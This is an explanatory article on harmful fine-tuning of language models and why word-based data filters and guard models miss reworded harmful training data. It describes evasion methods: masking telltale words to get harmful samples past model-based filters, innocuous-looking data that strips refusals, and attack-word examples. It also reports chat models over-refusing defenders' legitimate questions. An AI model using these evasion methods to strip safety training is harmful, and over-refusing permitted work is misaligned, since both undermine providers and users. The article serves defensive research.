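# Semantic and multi-stage defences against harmful fine-tuning, and why word filters fail

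## Fine-tuning services and how training data can undo a model's safety training

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety training, whether or not anyone intends it to. Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a robbery. A company that sells access to a model usually does this training once, before release. Some also run a fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the company trains a copy of its model on them. The new model may write in the customer's house style or sort support tickets correctly, but the same examples can also make it answer requests the original would have declined.

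Several large providers run such services. Google Cloud offers tuning of its Gemini models, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI, whose service featured in the first well-known experiments on the problem, is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Customers' tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

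### How a few hundred examples change a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A fine-tuning example pairs a request with the answer the customer wants, and the loss measures how far the model is from giving that answer. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right one: 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and only 0.11 if it is 0.9. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the total over a dataset as

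L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, uᵢ for the user's request in example i, sᵢ for any standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ for the wanted answer.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

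θ_new = θ_old − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) splits the average into a sum over harmless samples and a sum over harmful ones. The difficulty is that the standard update adds the two sums and computes each sample's contribution in the same way, whether the sample is harmless or harmful.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with few examples. OpenAI's customer guide sets a minimum of 10 and reports improvements with 50 to 100, while Google Cloud gives hundreds to thousands as the typical size. These small datasets are enough because the model can already write a tax summary or a polite refusal, and fine-tuning mostly changes which of its existing abilities it uses. The change also extends beyond the customer's task, because the same weights produce every answer. An update that makes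 the model more willing to answer questions about tax forms may also change its reply to a question about poisons. Many services train only a small set of added weights, usually through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), but those weights also affect every answer.

### Why safety training wears off

Safety training works the same way. The provider trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer. The customer's loss function usually contains no term for refusals, so nothing in it preserves them as later fine-tuning changes the weights. A provider could repeat the safety training after each job. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why providers generally do not: it costs too much to do for every customer, and it may undo some of the customization the customer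 wanted. The provider therefore assumes that the refusals will survive, an assumption that *SafeTuneBed* (2025) states explicitly.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this assumption could fail badly. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning, using 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst score 1.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 88.8% of the time after training on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

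Harmless data also weakened the models' safety training, though less. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2's rose from almost nothing to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with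 a median rise of 22 points in compliance, whereas training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall, with harmful answers to as many as 85.7% of test requests after training on only 100 innocent examples. The training method probably explains part of the gap. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA softens the early loss of safety. When Cao and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, compliance reached 41 to 84%. Cao and colleagues used eight models, all openly downloadable and with at most 32 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to the proprietary models behind commercial services.

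Researchers still disagree about why refusals break so easily. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several candidate explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it sits in a small share of the weights, and that a model tends to revert toward its original training. Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model may forget the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the answer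 begins, the internal states for harmful requests had drifted toward those for harmless ones.

Guo and colleagues describe the same failure as a broken link between detecting harm and refusing, and found that a few refusal examples were enough to restore refusals. Openly harmful data may do more damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples quickly displaced the internal directions that refusal depends on in Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that generic forgetting alone does not explain the loss.

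Training on an unrelated task can change the weights that safety depends on. This is surprising if safety depends on a handful of directions among billions (a direction is a particular combined change to many weights), because a random step would almost always miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the customer's loss bends training toward those directions even when the first steps avoid them. Movement along them then grows at least with the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it is at least proportional to λγ²t⁴, where λ is how steeply safety falls off along the sensitive directions and γ is how strongly the customer's task is coupled to them. Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by sixteen.

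The theorem assumes that the starting model is already optimal at its safety task, and the result depends heavily on γ. If the theory is right, γ must be close to zero for most of the mathematics and medical data that Cao and colleagues tried.

### The customer and the provider

In the services discussed here, the customer controls the data and perhaps one or two training settings. The provider controls everything else: the base model and its safety training, the filtering of uploaded data, the training method, the tests after training and the decision to release the model. The provider also keeps the weights, and the customer receives only an address for sending requests to the model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from cases where an attacker edits weights directly or publishes a doctored add-on for others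 to download.

Freely downloadable models are out of scope because anyone with the weights can train them on private hardware, where no provider's checks run. Tinker, a service for training openly available models, is a borderline case. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes how customers write their own training loop and loss function while the company supplies the computing, so a defence that requires the provider to choose the training method would not fit.

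Customers who upload harmful data may be malicious or careless. A malicious customer wants to remove the model's refusals, either to use the resulting model or, in a scenario Huang and colleagues raise, to embarrass a provider that may be liable for what its servers send out. A careless customer has collected harmful material by accident, for instance in old chat logs, and has not checked for it or has no means of checking. Huang and colleagues consider carelessness more common. Careless customers do not adapt to a filter and would probably welcome a warning. Malicious customers can study what the filter rejects and try again, so a check that works well on accidental contamination may do poorly against them.

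Fine-tuning can also undo safety training when the customer has done nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who builds a chatbot for high school students on clean data, trusts the original model's safety training, and doesn't test whether the fine-tuned model is still safe.

### Explicit and implicit harmful data

Explicit harmful data are training samples whose harmful content a reader can see, such as a request for a letter to frighten a neighbour into moving out, followed by the letter. Implicit harmful data look harmless but weaken the safety training of a model that learns from them. An example is a request for tips on keeping houseplants alive, answered at once with a cheerful numbered list. After training on 1,600 everyday examples from Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B began to answer a request about robbing a bank that it had previously declined. When it was trained for the same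 amount on mathematics problems instead, it still declined.

Implicit harmful data can be created innocently or deliberately. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on them, its answers to 87.3% of the harmful test requests received the worst possible score.

Implicit harm also depends on the model, not just the text. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the mathematics problems barely affected seven models but raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in the eighth, OLMo-2-13B. Even a reviewer with perfect judgment who read every problem would have no grounds for predicting this increase.

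### Measuring harm and the cost of preventing it

Four measures recur in the research. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the fine-tuned model answers harmfully, usually as judged by another model. Researchers use this term even when nobody is attacking. The detection rate is the share of harmful samples, jobs or requests that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Utility is how well the fine-tuned model does the customer's legitimate task.

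Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 samples, of which 50 are harmful. A filter flags 40 of the harmful samples and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, so its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%. The provider trains the model on the remaining 941 samples and tests it with 200 harmful requests. The model gives harmful answers to 30 of them, an attack success rate of 15%. It also gets 88 of 100 new examples of the customer's task right, compared with 90 for a model trained without the filter, so filtering reduced utility by two percentage points.

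Ten harmful samples got through in this example, as many as Qi and colleagues needed in 2023 to undo a model's safety training, though their dataset had no harmless data. Huang and colleagues show that harm rises with the harmful share of the dataset, so dilution helps. But Nguyen and colleagues held that share at 20% and found that larger datasets still did more damage, so the number of harmful samples matters too. False positives also make up a larger share of flags when harmful data are rare. With 5 harmful samples in the thousand instead of 50, the same filter would flag 4 of them along with about 20 harmless ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

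A model can lose its safety training and still perform well on the customer's task. Huang and colleagues trained a model to classify the sentiment of film reviews while mixing in more and more harmful data, and its accuracy on the reviews hardly changed as its answers to harmful requests got worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also makes the point that a good score on the customer's task is no evidence that the refusals survived. Attack success rates from different papers are not always directly comparable, because researchers define success differently. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score, while Cao and colleagues counted any answer that complied.

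### Where a provider can act

Before training, the provider can screen the uploaded samples and harden the base model so that fine-tuning does less damage to its safety training. During training, it can limit how far the weights move or how much the model learns from suspect samples. After training, it can test whether the new model still refuses harmful requests and withhold it if not. While the model is in use, the provider can check requests and answers.

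## Why filters that react to words miss reworded harmful data

The simplest way to screen uploaded samples is with a word filter, whose result depends only on which words or strings appear in a text. If xᵢ is 1 when string i occurs in the text and 0 when it does not, the result is a function only of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Two texts that contain the same strings from the filter's vocabulary therefore get the same result, even if one is a threat and the other is a news report about it.

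People use "keyword filter" to mean a keyword list, a trained classifier or a language model asked for a verdict, but only the list is keyword-based by design. A program flags any text that contains a word or phrase on the list. A trained classifier learns to reproduce the labels in a set of examples that people have marked harmful or harmless. Early classifiers scored words one at a time, so they were still word filters, although nobody had picked the words. Newer ones process whole sentences but may still rely on particular words. A language model asked for a verdict receives the text along with a policy or a question, such as whether the text would help someone commit a crime. Its verdict need not depend on particular words, but the model may have learned to associate some of them with harm.

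An engineer can read a keyword list and see what it will miss. With a modern classifier or language model, the engineer has to test whether the verdict changes when a text is reworded without changing its meaning, or when its meaning changes but the words stay the same.

### A spam list and six messages

Suppose an email provider blocks any message that contains the phrase "free prize". Six messages arrive, three of them spam. The last column shows what happens if the provider also blocks messages that contain "reward".

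| Message | Spam? | List: "free prize" | List: "free prize", "reward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim your free prize today | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| You have won a free prize, click here | Yes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Your complimentary reward is waiting, click here | Yes | Missed | Flagged |
| The school raffle has a free prize for every child | No | Flagged | Flagged |
| We are offering a reward for our lost cat | No | Passed | Flagged |
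| Can we move lunch to Friday? | No | Passed | Passed |

The short list misses one of the three spam messages, because the sender reworded it, and flags one of the three harmless messages, because a school used the same phrase. Its detection rate is 67% and its false positive rate is 33%. Adding "reward" raises the detection rate to 100% but doubles the false positive rate to 67%. If the provider instead narrowed the entry to "claim your free prize", the list would flag no harmless messages but miss two of the three spam messages.

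This trade-off arises because a longer list still flags everything the shorter one did, so adding an entry can't increase misses or reduce false alarms. The best entries are phrases that almost only spammers use. Once the list has those, the remaining candidates are words like "reward" and "click", which honest people use all the time.

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected a whole job if its filter flagged a single sample. If a filter's false positive rate is p and its mistakes are independent, a clean dataset of n samples passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that probability is 37%, so the service would reject nearly two in three clean datasets of that size. A provider with this rule has a strong incentive to make its filter lenient.

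### Spam filters and hate speech detectors

Spam filters ran into rewording two decades ago. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two common types that learned a weight for each word instead of using a fixed list. One of them, the naive Bayes filter, computes

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

and flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 2.3 to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam and more legitimate mail, so the threshold involves the same trade as the length of a list.

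Because the score is a sum, adding enough words typical of legitimate mail can cancel out the words typical of spam. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They estimated that adding 150 or fewer words would get half of the blocked spam past either filter, even though a human reader would still see the same advertisement. The more accurate filter was easier to evade. When simulated spammers could test words against the filters first, it blocked over 99% less spam, while naive Bayes blocked 63% less.

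Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. After they retrained both filters on disguised spam, each blocked about as much as it had before the attack. This works as long as the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining may be harder for a fine-tuning service. People who receive spam that gets through can report it, and their reports become new training examples. Nobody reads a harmful training sample that gets through, and the provider may never identify it.

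Hate speech detectors had problems with both rewording and innocent use. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test texts in 29 groups, each testing one thing. Many of the harmless texts differ from a hateful one by only a few words. The researchers used the texts to test two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of texts each system labelled correctly in five of the groups.

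| Kind of text | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of hatred | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hatred with swapped letters ("I haet …") | Hateful | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Hatred with spaces inside words | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Negated hatred ("No … deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
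| Hatred quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja did well on the last two rows mainly because it labelled nearly everything harmless. The other three systems missed more hatred when the spelling changed, and labelled most negated or quoted hatred as hateful. But they did more than match words, since all three almost always passed harmless swearing while catching at least 73% of hateful texts that contained swear words. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the systems had to some extent learned simple keyword rules, such as that a slur is always hateful.

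Language models have since closed much of this gap, and they seem to have learned to handle odd spelling sooner than quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports tests of three older open models on the same texts. Llama 3 missed only 6% to 8% of hateful texts with added spaces or with digits in place of letters, but it misjudged 94% of the texts that quoted hatred to condemn it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports far better results for four newer models tested in September 2026. All of them scored between 95% and 97% on HateCheck when hateful and harmless texts counted equally, compared with 69% for Perspective in 2020.

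Single words can still change the newer models' verdicts. MiniMax M3.1 Flash misjudged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hatred to oppose it. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted but still treated them as objectionable. Wang and Song also changed only the group named in 325 hateful sentences. This altered Hy4 Preview's verdict at least once for 10.5% of the sentences, the highest rate of any model, and MiniMax's for 0.9%. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women more often than those about any other group, and tended to describe them as personal dislike. Giving it a written definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic made no statistically significant difference to that gap.

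Reclaimed slurs, which members of a community use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared how eight models judged 300 posts with the judgments of people from the communities concerned. Four were guard models, which are trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe, and four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. The slurs may not be the whole explanation, though, because its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The models in this audit are also older than those Wang and Song tested.

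### What trained defences learn from their examples

Classifiers pick up these habits from their training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined this in defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a text so that a model follows them instead of its intended task. The training data for these defences are prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. If most attacks share a few phrases and come late in the prompt, a model can reach a low training loss by detecting the phrases or the position. Training does not penalize this shortcut unless the data also include harmless prompts that look like attacks.

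Li, Yu and colleagues hypothesised that a defended model would wrongly reject harmless text more often if the text came late in a prompt or contained words common in attacks, and that it would do worse on topics missing from the defence's training data. They tested two defences that retrain the model itself, StruQ and SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. They also tested the hypothesis about words on five separate detectors. Every prompt in the tests was harmless, so every rejection was a mistake.

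To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, drawing on 100 science questions, 1,204 general knowledge questions and 30 competition mathematics problems. On the general knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. For Mistral with SecAlign, the figures were 1.1% and 89.6%. Part of the effect in Llama 3 may be intended, because the second question was in a separate input field and StruQ trains models to prioritise instructions over the contents of such fields. Mistral received both questions in the same field, so its result is better evidence for the hypothesis.

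To test the effect of words, they used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words that often appear in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override". They compared the results with those for about 4,000 ordinary safe prompts, then removed the three words from each of the 113 prompts and tested them again. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary safe prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
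|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The paper claims that a single attack word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That number comes from LakeraGuard's rise from 9.1% to 58.5%, but the two figures are for different prompts, and those in the second group contain three attack words each. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because only the words differ. Removing the attack words cut ProtectAIv2's false alarms by 30 percentage points and LakeraGuard's by 11, but made almost no difference to Deepset, which flagged most harmless prompts either way. The effect of the words therefore varies widely between detectors. Li, Yu and colleagues also report that inserting neutral technical terms did not have the same effect, but they give no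 figures for this.

The evidence for the hypothesis about topics is weak. Mistral's average accuracy on the three sets of exam questions fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. But the study has no comparison with familiar topics, so the defences may have made the model worse at everything. Five of the six averages also match those from the two-question test, which suggests that the study counted the position effect twice.

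The study used only harmless prompts, so it measured false alarms but not missed attacks. Its results suggest, but do not show, that a detector that depends on certain words would also miss attacks that avoid them.

### Words, bluntness and topic

Some recent work suggests that guard models respond to something broader than individual words. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested a guard called Qwen3Guard, which had flagged only 26% of the mildly worded harmful requests it was given. Without changing the text, the researchers shifted the guard's internal state in the direction that blunter wording would have moved it. The guard then flagged 91% of the same requests, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. The experiment covered one guard and one kind of intervention, and the paper describes the result as consistent with the view that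 verdicts follow wording, but not proof of it.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) presents evidence that keywords alone don't explain why chat models refuse legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems. Given one refused and one answered question, a predictor based on keywords would pick out the refused one 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A predictor based on a numerical summary of the whole question's meaning would do so 83% of the time. The models seem to react to a general area of subject matter, which would make them harder to fool with a change of vocabulary than a keyword list is. But this is bad for defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them. A filter for training data may also behave differently from these chat models.

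Training can make a guard less reliant on words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports on a small guard model that did well on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and outperformed several much larger guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training a guard on pairs of texts that share a topic and, where possible, a vocabulary, but have opposite intentions, so the guard has to use intention to identify the harmful text. Such pairs should mainly reduce false alarms. To reduce misses, a guard would also need examples that keep the harmful intention but drop the alarming words.

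Even a classifier that understands a text can mislabel it. According to *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a classifier trained to write down the user's intention before labelling a request often described a harmless intention correctly but still labelled the request harmful because of words in it. Further training that tied the label more closely to the stated intention appeared to help.

### Masked words and the meaning of a "safe" verdict

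The most direct evidence about fine-tuning data comes from Li, Wang and Li, who tested filters that used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge samples, without a word list. They found that masking telltale words, in combination with other changes, raised the share of harmful training samples that passed these filters from about 1% to about 80%. They infer that such filters rely too much on harmful keywords.

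Their test of the separate components only partly supports this. Masking produced the largest gain, but they tested it only on top of another change, so the gain could depend on the combination.

A test of masking alone would not rule out a second explanation, which is that a masked text contains less harmful information than the original, just as a cake recipe with the ingredients crossed out no longer tells a reader how to bake the cake. The filter may therefore be right to pass a masked sample. Human reviewers could help to distinguish the two explanations. If they can still tell what the masked samples are for and the filter cannot, the filter is relying on words, but if they also judge the samples harmless, the filter's decision to pass them was reasonable.

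Such a verdict can still be wrong about how training on the sample will affect a model. In a separate experiment, Li, Wang and Li trained three small open models on masked samples without the other changes, and the models lost most of their safety training. This is probably because the samples still showed a model complying with a harmful request, and a model can learn to comply from that pattern even when the details are missing. Masked samples therefore fall between explicit and implicit harmful data, depending on how much a reader can still work out.

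A provider could flag samples with masked words, since most customers want a model that writes complete sentences, but this rule would also flag customers who remove names, addresses and medical details before uploading their records. Like the other entries on the list, it would trade missed harmful samples against false alarms. The provider needs a check that judges what a sample is for when a reader can still recognize the harm, and one that estimates the sample's effect on the model when the harm appears only after training.

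## Judging what a training sample means

Semantic review is a check that judges what a text means or is for, whatever its wording. If f(x) is its verdict on sample x, it should meet two conditions:

f(x) = f(x′) when x′ is a rewording of x with the same meaning

f(x) ≠ f(x″) when x″ shares most of its words with x but one is harmful and the other harmless

A provider has to test both conditions, because a check that passes every sample meets the first one perfectly.

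The meaning of a training sample depends on the request and the answer together. A request for help with a robbery followed by a refusal is good safety training data, but the same request followed by a plan is explicitly harmful data. A reviewer that receives only the request cannot tell the two samples apart.

### A test a provider could run

The provider could start with 200 samples that people have labelled, half of them harmful. For each one, writers produce five rewordings and a counterpart, which keeps most of the words but reverses the purpose. Part of one set might look like this:

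| Version | Request | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Write a letter to scare my tenant into leaving | A threatening letter | Harmful |
| Rewording | Draft a note that will frighten the person renting my flat into moving out | A threatening letter in other words | Harmful |
| Counterpart | Write a letter to the police about a man trying to scare my tenant into leaving | A complaint | Harmless |

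*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a similar collection of harmless prompts, built to find chat models that accept one phrasing of a request and refuse another. Each prompt has five variants, which change its vocabulary, formality, the bluntness of its keywords or the whole sentence.

The provider also needs to know how often verdicts change for no good reason. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* by changing only the spaces in a text. One model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts. It changed 14.9% when a person reworded the text, so the new wording accounts for only about two percentage points.

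A reviewer passes a set if it labels the original, all the rewordings and the counterpart correctly. The provider can also report the share of sets in which at least one rewording changed the verdict, but this share rises with the number of rewordings per set. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, 23% of sets with five rewordings will contain a change, and 40% of sets with ten.

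### Classifiers, guard models and written policies

A moderation classifier returns a probability for each of several harm categories, such as violence or self-harm, and the provider flags samples that score above a threshold it chooses. These classifiers are usually small and cheap to run. Their categories are fixed, so a provider that wants to detect insurance fraud, for example, has to collect labelled examples and retrain the classifier.

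Guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are language models trained for the same job. They typically receive the conversation with a description of the harm categories and answer with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a score ℓ for each possible answer, and the difference between the two scores determines the verdict:

m = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

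P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Rewording a sample nearly always changes m slightly, but the verdict changes only if m crosses the threshold.

Guard models take more compute to run than small classifiers, though probably not enough to matter here. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that 95% of its guard's checks took less than 275 milliseconds. At that speed, a provider could check 1,000 samples one after another in under five minutes. Errors are a bigger concern than delay. In a benchmark produced with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis found a trade-off between misses and false alarms among guard models too.

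A third kind of reviewer works from a policy written by the provider. In *SingGuard* (2026), the model receives a list of rules along with the text, and returns a verdict, the rule the text breaks and, optionally, its reasoning. The provider can change the rules without retraining the model. A rule can also draw distinctions that a category name cannot, such as allowing lessons on how scams work but not ready-to-send scam messages.

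*SafePro* (2026) compared the two approaches on instructions for professional tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, working from a written policy, did far better than Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories. The policy probably explains only part of the gap, because the OpenAI model is also larger and the researchers had matched its policy to the benchmark's definition of unsafe. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges were much more accurate than either.

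Policy-based review takes more compute per sample if the model writes out its reasoning, and someone has to write the policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, describe drafting and maintaining policies for particular fields as costly. Their system drafts a policy from web searches, and in several fields its drafts were competitive with expert-written sections.

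### Similarity to known examples

A provider can also compare new samples with ones that people have already labelled by using their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a text as a point in space. A separate model, called an encoder, produces the embeddings and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. For example, "My landlord threatened me" and "The owner of my flat tried to intimidate me" should be close together even though they share few words.

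Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a guard that uses this method alongside a language model's internal states. It stores embeddings of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. For each new text, it finds the 13 nearest examples and computes

score = Σᵢ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / dᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and dᵢ is its distance from the new text. Closer examples therefore count for more. With only three neighbours, two harmful ones at distances 0.1 and 0.4 and a harmless one at 0.2, the score would be 12.5 / 17.5, or 0.71.

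This takes little compute because the encoder is small, and the provider can cover a new kind of harm by adding examples. It also works fairly well for recognizing topics. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the embedding score ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 76% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Ronchetti used embeddings to judge whether an answer agreed with a passage, the figure was 46% to 56%. The encoder placed texts on the same subject close together whether or not they contradicted each other.

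Embeddings should therefore work well for matching reworded samples but poorly for telling a harmful sample from its harmless counterpart. A threat to a tenant and a complaint about that threat share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may have the same neighbours. Ronchetti did not test such pairs.

### How consistent guard models are

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports the most detailed measurements of consistency. One guard they tested gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. They used a small language model to paraphrase a larger set of answers and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then grouped the original answers by safety score (0.25 or below, between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.75 or above). The table shows the percentage of answers in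 each group for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 |

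Rewording often changed the guards' labels on answers they had confidently classified as unsafe, but rarely on those they had confidently classified as safe. This is the worse pattern for a provider, because rewording is more likely to let a harmful sample through than to block a harmless one.

The true rates are probably lower. Round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that few answers fell into the unsafe group. The paraphrase filter was also unreliable. On a standard test, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had closely matching meanings, and that share rose above 90% only with a strict confidence cut-off that discarded most genuine paraphrases. The published examples include "Don't let anyone in" paired with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which a careful reader might not accept as a paraphrase.

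Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent, without any new human labels. For each set of n paraphrases, they chose a target score p̂ and trained the guard to reduce

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the guard's safety score for paraphrase i. The obvious target is the average score, but it made the guards drift toward calling everything safe. Verdicts became more stable, while accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by about one percentage point. Pinneri and Louizos therefore used a target that ignores outliers. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is set by the less safe majority, and if a few score as much less safe, by the safer majority.

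With this target, the average rate of changed verdicts fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy rose by one to three points in five of the six guards and barely changed in the other. A more consistent guard could still be inaccurate. The larger ShieldGemma's rate of changed verdicts fell by nearly half, but it still labelled only 49% of the benchmark correctly.

The improvement partly carried over to styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six guards changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts, but three changed more of their confident "safe" ones, which probably means more false alarms on harmless text in an unusual style. Pinneri and Louizos studied natural variation in language and did not test the trained guards against people trying to evade them.

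Similar problems affect the models that researchers use to grade chatbot answers. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) retested these judges on the same content in different styles. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier work showed small changes in style can make judges miss substantially more harmful answers.

Newer guards look more stable, although the evidence is indirect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rewording the user's request in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than changing the spacing did. But the action stayed the same, and Gemini's verdicts were identical even when it did not receive the request. A filter for training data faces a harder test because it has to judge the text that the customer has reworded.

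### Harmful content in longer samples

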